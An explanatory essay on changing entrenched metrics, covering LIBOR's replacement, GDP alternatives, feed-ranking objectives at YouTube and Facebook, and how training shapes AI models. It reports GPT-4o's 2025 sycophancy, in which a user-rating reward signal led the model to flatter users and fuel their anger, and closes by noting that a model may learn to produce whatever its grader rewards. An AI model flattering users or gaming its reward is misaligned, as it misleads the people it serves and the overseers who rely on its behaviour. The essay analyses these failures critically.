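Officials' scores and money values are at the top because someone can change them without falsifying any data. In the earlier example of a country depleting its oil, a different discount rate was enough to turn a fall in NDP into a rise. Surveys are fairly safe while nothing depends on them. But if a befriending scheme's funding depended on its Wellbys, its staff could encourage grateful members to give higher marks. In the example above, an exaggeration of less than 0.2 points would make a failing scheme look worthwhile. In a country where criticism is dangerous, people may also say they are satisfied even if nobody prompts them.

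Physical measures are harder to falsify, but officials can still meet a physical target without achieving its purpose. For example, a plantation counts as forest on a satellite image even if hardly anything lives in it. Schrager's worry about long dashboards also applies here. A French law requires the government to report on well-being, and critics accuse the government of choosing flattering indicators.

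Publishing more detailed data may reduce over-reporting. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) compared Chinese cities' reported GDP with their night-time lights and found less apparent over-reporting where social media articles disclosed specific GDP data. Articles without such data had no similar association. This is a correlation, and cities that report GDP accurately may be more willing to publish the data.

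Reformers can also limit how much depends on any single number. If healthy life expectancy fell, a rule could require a minister to explain the fall to parliament instead of automatically cutting a department's budget. That gives officials less reason to cheat, although New Zealand's experience suggests that a minister may satisfy a weak duty with a single sentence. Reformers can also keep some measures out of the reward system and use them only as checks. Night-time lights can expose exaggerated growth partly because no official's promotion depends on them, so officials have little reason to install street lamps just to raise the measure.

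## Entrenched metrics that were replaced or sidelined

Entrenched metrics are sometimes replaced or sidelined. Regulators ended LIBOR, an interest rate used in contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. The United States changed its headline measure of output in 1991, and Ireland has largely stopped judging its economy by GDP. These three cases can't prove what makes a replacement work, but each had advantages that a replacement for GDP may lack.

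### How LIBOR outlived its scandal

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) began in 1986. Each working day, a panel of large banks reported the rates at which they could borrow without collateral, for periods from overnight to a year. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest rates and averaged the rest. Lenders around the world charged customers LIBOR plus a margin, so that their income rose and fell with their own borrowing costs.

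Banks could profit by slightly misstating their answers. If a bank receives LIBOR on $50 billion of derivatives, a rise of 0.01 percentage points earns it an extra $5 million a year. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay American authorities $360 million for attempting to manipulate the rate between 2005 and 2009, and the British regulator fined it a further $92.5 million. According to *The LIBOR Scandal* (2013), the investigation then spread to at least fifteen other banks.

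LIBOR stayed in use after the scandal. In September 2012 a British government review recommended reforming the rate rather than replacing it, because a replacement could destabilise the financial system and set off large-scale litigation, according to McGuireWoods' *LIBOR Reform* (2012). LIBOR got a new administrator, stricter controls and a regulator, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

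Better controls could not make up for a shortage of transactions. Since the financial crisis, banks had mostly stopped borrowing from one another in this way. In his speech *The future of LIBOR*, the FCA's chief executive (Bailey, 2017) gave an extreme example. For one currency and borrowing period, about a dozen banks submitted a rate every business day, but together they made only fifteen loans of suitable size in all of 2016. They based their other submissions on "expert judgement".

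People kept using LIBOR anyway. The most common reasons they gave the FCA were that others used it, the alternatives were less established, and contracts based on the alternatives were harder to trade. The same lock-in makes GDP hard to replace.

### A successor and an end date

In 2014 the Federal Reserve convened the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC), a group of banks and other financial firms, to find a successor for dollar contracts. In June 2017 the committee chose the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), the volume-weighted median rate on overnight loans backed by US government bonds. According to the American loan market's trade association (LSTA, 2023), SOFR is based on about $1 trillion of transactions a day. Banks therefore can't move it by misreporting an estimate. Other currencies got their own successor rates.

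Replacing LIBOR took an end date as well as a named successor. American regulators had warned since 2013 that banks might leave the LIBOR panels, but ARRC (2023) says most users did not take this seriously until Bailey's speech in July 2017. Bailey said that the FCA had worked hard to persuade banks to stay, that they would support LIBOR until the end of 2021, and that the FCA would no longer persuade or compel them after that. He pointed to Switzerland, where everyone had known for some time that a similar rate would not survive, but serious work on its replacement began only once there was an end date.

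Andrew Bailey, then head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), brought about the end of the interest rate benchmark LIBOR without banning it. The twenty banks that the rate depended on would rather have stopped producing it, so the FCA only had to say when it would stop asking them to continue.

In March 2021 the FCA confirmed that the main dollar rates would continue until June 2023, later than planned, which gave many old contracts time to expire. American supervisors had already told banks to stop writing new dollar LIBOR contracts by the end of 2021, so the extension did not mean that banks could keep using the rate as before.

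### Contracts that nobody could amend

Most LIBOR contracts had a fallback clause for when the rate was missing, but these clauses could handle only a gap of a few days, not the permanent end of LIBOR. Many required someone to telephone a few banks for quotes, which the banks would probably have refused to give. If that failed, a typical floating-rate bond would have become a fixed-rate bond, paying the last published LIBOR until it matured. A typical business loan would have switched to a much higher rate. Changing the terms of a bond, or of a loan with several lenders, often required the consent of every investor or lender.

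In 2020, the industry association ISDA published a protocol for derivatives. A firm that signed it accepted a new fallback in all its existing contracts with other signatories, so the parties did not have to renegotiate each contract. ARRC published model clauses for new loans and bonds. When the dollar panels closed, LSTA reported that about 35 per cent of the LIBOR loans in one market index switched automatically through such a clause. Borrowers and lenders had already amended many others.

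That still left "tough legacy" contracts, which would outlast LIBOR and had no workable fallback. New York passed a law for them in 2021, and Congress followed with the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act in March 2022. As the Federal Register (2023) explains, the Act treats contracts differently according to their fallback clauses:

- If the contract names a workable replacement, the parties use it.
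- If it names none, or relies on asking banks for quotes, a rate based on SOFR and selected by the Federal Reserve applies automatically.
- If it lets someone choose the replacement, that person can choose the Federal Reserve's rate and gets legal protection for doing so. If they don't choose in time, that rate applies anyway.

Congress had in effect rewritten private contracts, but only where the parties had left a gap in them. Argentina's creditors had no such statute to settle how to convert their securities, so they needed a court to decide.

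### One loan through the conversion

Suppose a company has borrowed $10 million at three-month LIBOR plus 2 per cent. The Federal Reserve's rule (reprinted in BankersOnline's *Sec. 253.4*) replaces three-month LIBOR with three-month Term SOFR plus 0.26161 per cent. The 2 per cent margin does not change. Term SOFR is a forward-looking version of SOFR, so the borrower knows the rate at the start of each three-month period.

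The final three-month dollar LIBOR, on 30 June 2023, was 5.54543 per cent. Bloomberg Law's *Libor Rates Set for Last Time, Closing Books on Five-Decade Run* (2023) reported that this was 0.266 percentage points above a market measure of expected overnight rates, so the example uses an assumed Term SOFR of 5.28 per cent.

| | LIBOR | Term SOFR with the spread | Term SOFR without it |
|---|---|---|---|
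| Benchmark | 5.54543% | 5.28% | 5.28% |
| Spread adjustment | n/a | 0.26161% | n/a |
| Margin | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Total | 7.54543% | 7.54161% | 7.28% |
| Interest on $10 million for a year at that rate | $754,543 | $754,161 | $728,000 |

Switching to SOFR changes the company's interest by $382 a year if the spread is added to SOFR, but without the spread the lender would lose more than $26,000 a year. LIBOR is normally higher than SOFR because it includes the risk that a bank will fail before it repays an unsecured loan, whereas SOFR loans are backed by government bonds.

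The 0.26161 per cent spread is the median gap between three-month LIBOR and SOFR over the five years to 5 March 2021, when the FCA confirmed LIBOR's end dates. A few weeks of panic, when the gap becomes very wide, have little effect on a median. Each borrowing period got its own spread, from 0.00644 per cent for overnight LIBOR to 0.71513 per cent for twelve-month LIBOR.

ARRC (2021) rejected a spread that moved with the market because it would have depended on the same thin markets that had undermined LIBOR. Such a spread would in principle have tracked LIBOR better than a fixed one. In ARRC's tests on data from 1999 to 2019, however, the return on a loan with five years left differed from that on a LIBOR loan by an average of 0.11 percentage points a year with a moving spread and 0.08 with a fixed one.

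The conversion was more gradual for consumers, whose spread started at the actual gap just before the switch and moved in equal daily steps to the fixed figure over a year. If the gap had been 0.10 percentage points, a borrower with a three-month LIBOR loan would have had a spread of about 0.18 after six months and 0.26161 after twelve. ARRC calculated that if LIBOR had ended in early 2015 without this phase-in, some borrowers' rates would have jumped by about 0.3 percentage points.

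Some contracts, especially those under foreign law, still needed a published rate called LIBOR. For another fifteen months, the FCA made the administrator publish "synthetic" one-, three- and six-month dollar rates, calculated as Term SOFR plus the fixed spread. Only old contracts could use them. The last rates appeared on 30 September 2024, after which all 35 of LIBOR's combinations of currency and borrowing period had ended, according to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024).

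### Who gained and who lost

A fixed spread is fair on average over the period used to calculate it, but not to every borrower on every date. ArentFox Schiff's *The End of LIBOR* notes that one-month LIBOR and one-month Term SOFR were roughly equal from December 2019 to December 2021. A company that converted a $10 million loan during that time and accepted the one-month spread of 0.11448 per cent would have started paying about $11,400 more a year.

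Homeowners with adjustable-rate mortgages also seem to have lost slightly. About $800 billion of these loans still used LIBOR when it ended. *Twisting ARMs*, by Lucas, Willen and Wilson, estimates that the conversion transferred $247 million, or about 0.03 per cent of the outstanding loans, from borrowers to lenders. It attributes the transfer to the spread, which reflected the gap between LIBOR and SOFR in wholesale markets rather than in the mortgage market. The estimate assumes that the historical difference between LIBOR mortgages and those linked to government bond yields is the fair adjustment. The Urban Institute had predicted that borrowers might benefit, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *LIBOR Termination Has Potential to Benefit ARM and Reverse Mortgage Borrowers*.

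The choice of SOFR may have mattered more than the spread. Sun (2024), in *Benchmark Rate Mismatch*, argues that the choice favoured big banks, which borrow heavily against government bonds, so their costs follow SOFR. Smaller banks rely more on unsecured borrowing. If the rate on that borrowing rises from 5 to 6 per cent while SOFR stays at 5, a small bank pays more for its funds but earns no more on loans tied to SOFR. Sun found that small banks' shares fell after the announcement and that they lost business to larger ones. A benchmark weighted 57 per cent to SOFR and 43 per cent to an unsecured rate would have been best for bank shareholders as a whole.

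Large banks dominated the committee that chose SOFR, and Sun regards the result as successful lobbying. The evidence that small banks lost is stronger than the evidence that lobbying was the reason, because the committee also wanted a rate based on a deep market that would survive a crisis, which would have favoured SOFR even without lobbying. Sun's data stop at the end of 2019, before most old loans had converted, so they mostly show how banks and investors responded to the announcement.

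The transition was expensive even for those whose payments hardly changed. ARRC says it took billions of dollars and millions of hours of work. More than 400 firms and other organisations joined ARRC's working groups.

### The American switch of 1991

The United States had far less trouble changing its headline measure of output from the older gross national product (GNP) to GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis made the switch in late 1991 as part of a larger revision of the accounts. The profits of a Japanese-owned car factory in Ohio count towards American GDP but not American GNP, because they belong to foreigners.

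The Bureau had good reasons to switch to GDP, which covers the same geographic area as figures for employment and industrial production and is therefore more useful for following the domestic economy. Most other rich countries already used GDP as their main measure, so in this case a common standard favoured the change.

Almost nobody had a reason to object to the switch from GNP to GDP. American earnings abroad and foreign earnings in America nearly cancelled out, so the two measures differed by less than 1 per cent. For example, if GDP is 1,000, residents earn 25 abroad and foreigners earn 20 in the country, GNP is 1,005. Growth rates were usually almost the same too, so the change did not make any president's record look much better or worse. The Bureau also kept publishing GNP, so anyone with a contract or formula based on it could keep using it.

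The episode is weak evidence that a country could adopt a very different measure, but it shows that a statistical office can change which number leads its press release without first getting everyone to rewrite their rules.

### Ireland's modified national income

The same switch would have mattered a great deal in Ireland, where foreign companies earn a large share of the profits. In July 2016 the Central Statistics Office reported that real GDP had grown by 26.3 per cent in 2015, a result the economist Paul Krugman called "leprechaun economics". The office later revised the figure to about 25 per cent. Employment grew by only about 3 per cent that year. GDP rose so much more because a few multinationals had moved intellectual property, such as patents, to their Irish subsidiaries, and the income from it now counted as Irish output.

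The obvious remedy was gross national income (GNI), today's name for GNP, which excludes profits that belong to foreigners, but only the profit left after depreciation. If an Irish subsidiary earns 100 from patents that lose 60 of their value during the year, GNI excludes the 40 of profit that belongs to its American parent but still includes the other 60.

| Measure | Calculation | Effect on the Irish total |
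|---|---|---|
| GDP | All the income from the patents | +100 |
| GNI | 100 − 40 of foreign profit | +60 |
| Modified GNI | 60 − 60 of depreciation | 0 |

Irish residents gained nothing in this example, and only the last measure shows that. An expert group led by the governor of the central bank recommended modified GNI (GNI*), and the statistics office first published it in 2017. GNI* also excludes depreciation on leased aircraft and the retained profits of companies that have moved their legal headquarters to Ireland but are still mainly foreign-owned.

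In the first estimates for 2016, Ireland's GDP was about €275 billion and its GNI* about €189 billion. Government debt was therefore 73 per cent of GDP, a moderate level, but 106 per cent of GNI*, which put Ireland among the more indebted countries in Europe.

| Decision | Measure |
|---|---|
| The finance ministry's and fiscal council's assessments of whether debt is affordable | Mainly GNI* |
| The central bank's national measure of whether lending is excessive | GNI* |
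| EU limits on deficits and debt | GDP |
| Contributions to the EU budget | GNI, without the Irish modifications |
| Yearly payments into the Future Ireland Fund, a state savings fund | GDP |

Ireland can't change the EU rules alone, so it has to keep producing GDP figures. Its use of GDP for the savings fund is more surprising, because the Irish parliament wrote that rule itself in 2024, seven years after GNI* appeared. The law sets the yearly payment at 0.8 per cent of GDP, or about €4 billion on a GDP of roughly €500 billion. The same percentage of GNI*, which is roughly €300 billion, would be about €2.4 billion. The choice has some logic, since the fund is meant to save part of the tax that Ireland collects from the same multinationals. It also shows that a government can know GDP is a misleading measure of its economy and still find it convenient in a formula.

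Ireland has sidelined GDP in its own economic debate without replacing it. It could do so partly because a growth rate of 26 per cent was so absurd that even a government tempted to boast of it had little to gain by defending it. Other countries' GDP figures are seldom so easy to ridicule. GNI* is also a narrow measure of who receives income, and it counts housework and lost forests no better than GDP does.

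### What a replacement for GDP lacks

These cases suggest five conditions that make it easier to replace a metric. The last column applies them to a worldwide replacement for GDP.

| Condition | LIBOR | United States, 1991 | Ireland | Replacement for GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An authority can end the old number | Yes | Not needed, as GNP continued | No | No |
| One named successor | Yes, for each currency | Yes | Yes | No, though NDP is the nearest candidate |
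| A conversion rule | A fixed spread | Not needed | None for EU rules | None |
| A date | Yes | Yes, for the new headline | None for EU rules | Only for introducing the new NDP |
| The successor measures nearly the same thing | Mostly | Yes | The figures differ greatly | NDP does in many countries, but well-being indices do not |

A change doesn't need all five. The United States switched from GNP to GDP without ending GNP or writing a conversion rule, because the two totals were so close. LIBOR and SOFR differed more, so regulators needed a spread, a deadline and finally a statute. Ireland could not end GDP, and the rules it shares with other countries still use it.

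The first condition is the hardest for GDP to meet. The FCA could let LIBOR end because little activity remained in the market behind it and the banks wanted to stop submitting rates. Statistical offices can still produce GDP, governments want it, and it remains useful for managing an economy. The UN Statistical Commission can recommend that countries give NDP more prominence, but it can't tell them to stop calculating GDP, and it would have no good reason to.

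Reformers could more realistically ask the bodies that set particular rules to switch, using the method of the LIBOR conversion, which gave each LIBOR rate its own spread. The EU could likewise give each country its own debt limit in NDP, since a common limit would favour some members over others. In the earlier example of two countries with debts of 70.6 and 75 per cent of NDP, those percentages would become their limits.

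Neither country would gain or lose at the switch, but each would then have a new incentive not to deplete its resources faster. Suppose the first country is exactly at its limit when faster depletion lowers its NDP from 85 to 82 per cent of GDP. Its debt of 60 per cent of GDP is now 73.2 per cent of NDP, which puts it in breach. But a country that was already depleting its resources quickly would get a permanently looser limit. The EU could move every country gradually to a common limit, as the phase-in for consumers did with the LIBOR spread, though governments that expected to lose would have reason to veto this.

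This method suits NDP because NDP is measured in money and usually moves with GDP. It would not work for a score that combines health, trust and emissions, because a debt limit cannot be set at 60 per cent of a score. Such a measure could still replace GDP as the headline figure or help to set budget priorities, since neither use requires converting contracts.

Making a replacement easy to adopt also conflicts with making it worthwhile. People accepted SOFR because the conversion was designed to leave their payments almost unchanged. But advocates of a new measure of progress hope it will show that some countries are doing worse than GDP suggests and that governments should act differently. A conversion rule can postpone that conflict until after the switch, but a replacement that never made any government look worse would not be worth adopting.

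## Changing what a deployed AI product is optimised for

A company can change the objective of its own AI product without a treaty, a court case or the agreement of its competitors. YouTube did so in one day in March 2012. Lock-in is much weaker here than for GDP, but advertisers, creators, employees and users come to depend on the old objective, so managers can take years to accept a change that is quick to implement.

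### From a company metric to a score

A feed such as Facebook's gets its objective in two steps. Managers first choose a company metric, such as daily users or hours watched, and judge the product by it. Engineers then build a ranking system that should raise the metric. For each post a user could see, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely that user is to like it, comment on it or share it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest scores first:

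score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reaction) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

The model learns the probabilities (P) from data, but people choose the weights (w). In documentation that Twitter released in 2023, a like had half the weight of a retweet, and a reply that the tweet's author answered had 75 times the weight of a retweet, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

A chatbot gets its objective during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this works for ChatGPT. Developers give the model a prompt, rate its answers using several reward signals, and adjust the model to make higher-rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Engineers have to train a new version of the chatbot to change the balance of these signals, whereas they can change a feed's ranking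 weights at once because the system applies them whenever somebody opens the app.

### How new weights reorder a feed

*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on internal Facebook documents, lists the points Facebook adopted in early 2018 for responses to a post. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction was worth 5, and a comment of about five words or more was worth 30. Suppose a feed contains three posts, and the model predicts these responses from every 100 viewers.

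| Post | Likes | Reactions | Long comments | Score if each counts 1 | Score with the 2018 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30 | 2 | 1 | 33 | 70 |
| A recipe | 18 | 4 | 0 | 22 | 38 |
| A political insult | 5 | 8 | 3 | 16 | 135 |

The insult moves from last place to first, although the predictions are the same. Facebook later cut the value of an angry reaction to zero. Even if all eight reactions to the insult were angry, that change would lower its score only to 95, and its comments would keep it in first place. The photo would overtake it only if Facebook also cut the value of a comment below 17.5 points.

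Facebook also adjusted the points for how well people knew each other, multiplying them by 0.3 for strangers. If all the responses to the insult came from strangers, its original score would fall to 40.5, below the photo's but still above the recipe's.

### YouTube's move from views to watch time

In 2011 YouTube designed its recommendations to get as many views as possible. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), which draws on an interview with the engineering director Cristos Goodrow, describes the resulting problem. A user looking for footage of a fight would click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The user would then try another video, and the system counted each view as a success even when the video was not what the user wanted.

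On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. Views immediately fell by about 20 per cent, but just as many people kept visiting the site. By May the average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. YouTube later extended the change to search. When it explained the change that year, YouTube acknowledged that the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than keeping viewers engaged.

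Watch time is a better proxy for what viewers value, but people also spend hours on videos they later regret. Critics complained that it rewarded outlandish and offensive material, and Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was looking for a measure of "quality watch time". In 2021 YouTube described such a measure. The company asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Most people do not answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given. YouTube keeps some real answers out of the model's training to check its predictions.

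Suppose people watch a video of a celebrity quarrel for 10 minutes on average and a language lesson for 6. The model predicts that 30 per cent of viewers would rate the quarrel highly and 80 per cent would rate the lesson highly. Multiplying watch time by these percentages gives 3 minutes of valued watch time for the quarrel and 4.8 for the lesson.

Ratings are still a proxy. YouTube points out that some viewers would be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and science, it therefore uses assessments by human evaluators, which can override the other signals. YouTube did not disclose how much weight it gives the surveys, so outsiders cannot tell how much they changed what people see.

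### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook called its 2018 point system "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In public it presented the change as good for users. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) described it as a shift towards connecting with people and away from "consuming media in isolation". Internally, staff also worried that people were commenting, liking and resharing less.

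Both motives were probably genuine. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site, and changes made in 2017 had already reduced use by about 50 million hours a day, according to Nieman Lab.

Staff built the first version in just over a month. They asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which interactions they found meaningful. They also used experiments to predict how many more posts people would write if they received more likes or comments. The points therefore reflected what would keep people active as well as what they valued.

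*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), reports that Facebook's researchers soon found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. Parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own tactics, and a Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. But the company's data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new system favoured. Nieman Lab (2021) noted that staff also raised concerns about amplifying anger.

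Facebook corrected the meaningful social interactions (MSI) system much faster when it reduced usage than when it rewarded hostility. In April 2018, staff found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used the Android app each day. By the end of September, Facebook was using a different balance of content, with more video, in 11 countries.

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting posts that had spread beyond the original author's friends and followers. The company made a related change a year later, but mainly for civic and health information. When staff asked to extend it, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea, but not to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to an internal memo. The company announced broader tests of a similar fix in August 2021.

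Facebook planned to cut the value of the angry reaction to zero around October 2020. According to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a brief summary of press reports, the cut had no effect on engagement. If so, Facebook could have made it much earlier without losing engagement.

### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

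In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to the combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented scores shows how this can happen.

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Reward if ratings count for 10% | Reward if ratings count for 50% |
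|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Once user ratings count for more than 37.5 per cent of the reward, training favours the flattering answer.

OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good before the launch. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched it anyway. The trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal. OpenAI needed an independent check, as night-time lights are for GDP. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

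OpenAI corrected the fault quickly. On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because it still had that version, it did not need to find out whether more training would remove the fault. Users also had only a few days to get used to the new version.

### Users who wanted the old model back

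Withdrawing GPT-4o altogether was harder, because some people had used it for more than a year. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Willison (2025) noted that consumer accounts lost the older models as soon as they received the new one. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. VentureBeat reported that by 12 August all paying users had it by default, and that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman also called the sudden withdrawal a mistake.

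Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o during nine days that month. About 13 per cent described relying on the model for work or similar tasks, and 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment. Complaints about a loss of choice were associated with demands for rights, and Lai argues that the forced change helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. The posts came from 381 accounts that had joined a protest, so they help explain the objections but cannot show how many users shared them.

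The dispute continued after the model returned. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 posts with the same hashtag up to March 2026. Some concerned changes to the model while it was still available. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

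On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, and that newer models offered more warmth and more control over style. Making the successor resemble the old model eased the change, much as adding a spread to SOFR eased the move from LIBOR. The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored it only to paying users. It could also represent half a million people, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

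The model has disappeared in stages. Developers who build on it through OpenAI's programming interface, or API, have kept it longest.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT for most users |
| 17 February 2026 | The API version that followed ChatGPT's updates |
| 3 April 2026 | GPT-4o in the custom chatbots of business and education customers |
| 23 October 2026 | The original May 2024 version in the API |
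| 14 January 2027 | The last two general-purpose versions in the API |

These dates come from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and *Deprecations*, and from a later OpenAI schedule. The company announced the last shutdown only three months ahead, although its normal minimum notice for generally available models is six months. Some developers may be able to keep a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

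### Experiments with other rankings

Researchers outside a platform cannot normally change its ranking, but a browser extension can reorder the posts on a user's own screen. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested such an extension on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign and published the results in 2025. For ten days, a language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes in the feeds of 1,256 participants, and the extension showed some people fewer of these posts and others more. Those who saw fewer felt warmer towards the opposing party and those who saw more felt colder, by just over 2 points on a 100-point scale in each case.

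Smitha Milli and colleagues, also in 2025, compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking chose with those that the same users would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured angry and hostile political tweets, and users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. When the researchers ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, hostility fell, but users might have seen more posts that matched their views. The study compared possible feeds, so it could not show how people would behave after months with the new ranking.

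In a longer experiment, run in 2023 and published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more with the platform, and some of their political views moved to the right. Switching in either direction had no detectable effect on hostility between parties. This does not contradict Piccardi's result, because a chronological feed can still contain many hostile posts.

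In a three-month experiment around the 2020 American election, people spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram when a chronological feed replaced engagement ranking altogether. Narrower changes may not reduce use. YouTube reported that watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months when it demoted sensational tabloid videos. Most of the outside experiments were too short to show whether people would eventually leave or come to use a calmer feed more.

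Commercial incentives may favour the worse chatbot. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a trial in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. People given the more sycophantic chatbots became less satisfied with their in-person social interactions, but were more likely to return to the chatbot. A company that judged the two versions by repeat use would choose the more sycophantic one.

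### The people who depend on the old objective

In 2020 almost all of Facebook's $86 billion in revenue came from selling its users' attention to advertisers, so a change that reduces usage threatens the company's income even if no advertiser lobbies against it. YouTube's switch to watch time was easier to accept because longer viewing gave it more chances to show advertisements.

Creators and publishers can lose income suddenly. One YouTube creator told Goodrow he would have to go back to work because he could no longer pay his mortgage. After Facebook's change, traffic in the first half of 2018 was 13 per cent lower at BuzzFeed and 53 per cent lower at Topix, a local news site, than in the previous six months. A company could reduce such losses by publishing the new measure before using it. YouTube did not give creators detailed watch-time figures until months after it had changed its recommendations.

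Employees may resist changing a metric because their success depends on it. Fortune reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics to decide how to pay staff as well as how to design its software. If a team's bonus depends on watch time, an engineer who proposes showing fewer addictive videos is asking colleagues to accept less money. Managers therefore need to change staff targets at the same time as they change how videos are ranked.

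A faulty objective can also give people a reason to defend it. YouTube's old system rewarded people who made misleading videos for a living, and they complained when it stopped. Some of GPT-4o's users valued a warmth that may have come partly from the same kind of training that had made it too agreeable. Losing the model could hurt users who were sincerely attached to it, even if the company was right to change it. The longer a product keeps such an objective, the more people are likely to depend on it, so it is easier to correct early.

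### Whether AI inherits the economy's goals

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) trace such problems to the economy in which companies build AI. They argue that the present economy pursues endless growth at the expense of human well-being and the environment. AI companies compete for profit and market share, so their systems are likely to serve those goals. In their view, aligning AI with human values requires aligning the economy with those values first. They also fear that a superintelligent system trained to pursue growth could treat people as resources to exploit.

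Facebook's history supports part of this argument. The company wanted more activity, measured it in points and hesitated to accept fixes that might lower the total. But GPT-4o's sycophancy raises a serious objection, because a different economy would probably not have prevented it. The new reward signal was based on users' ratings of the answers, not on revenue or GDP. A non-profit cooperative with no advertisers or growth target might well have used the same ratings and produced the same flattery.

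Goodhart's law applies to measures of well-being too. Ruan and colleagues, who want to judge AI by its effect on human flourishing, stress that their measure is not a "ready-made universal reward function". O'Neill and colleagues are too quick to infer how a model is trained from its company's motives. A company can seek growth and still train a model to give correct and safe answers, because customers will pay for them.

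This objection does not refute the narrower claim that economic incentives influence which proxies companies choose and, above all, which mistakes they are willing to correct. OpenAI could restore an earlier model without losing much, whereas Facebook's managers worried about losing activity. These cases do not include a comparable non-profit product, so we cannot tell from them how much better a different kind of owner would do.

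One proposed remedy, "satisficing", could work even without a new economy. O'Neill and colleagues recommend meeting several minimum standards at once instead of pushing one measure as high as possible. Zuckerberg's condition for the reshare fix protected engagement, but a company could set a minimum standard that protects users instead. In the three-post example, it could exclude any post likely to make more than 5 in 100 viewers react angrily, then rank the others as before. That would remove the insult, which remained when the value of an angry reaction was cut to zero. The rule could also hide a report of a massacre, which readers would have good reason to be angry about, so the company would still have to decide which kinds of anger to count.

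## Changing the aims of a trained AI model

A large language model's code calculates the next word from the words so far, using billions of numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers, and any aims the model has are encoded somewhere in them. Unlike a feed's ranking formula, the code has no line that specifies a goal, so to change the model's aims, developers usually have to train it further and then test what the training did.

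### Specification, reward and disposition

Developers write a specification of how a model should behave, then train the model with a reward signal. Training leaves the model with dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations. Users encounter only these dispositions, which may match neither the specification nor the reward.

| What developers change | Immediate effect | What remains uncertain |
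|---|---|---|
| The specification | Staff and graders have new rules | Whether the model will follow them |
| The reward signal | Future training scores answers differently | Which disposition will earn the new reward |
| The parameters, by further training | The model behaves differently | What it will do in situations the training did not cover |

Different dispositions can earn the same reward. OpenAI gives the example of software meant to find disease in X-rays that instead learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. Suppose that 90 per cent of the images from one hospital show disease and 10 per cent of those from another do. A program that recognises only the hospital is right 90 per cent of the time, the same score as one that detects disease with 90 per cent accuracy, but it would be useless at a third hospital. A language model may similarly learn to produce whatever its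 grader rewards, even where that differs from what its developers intended.

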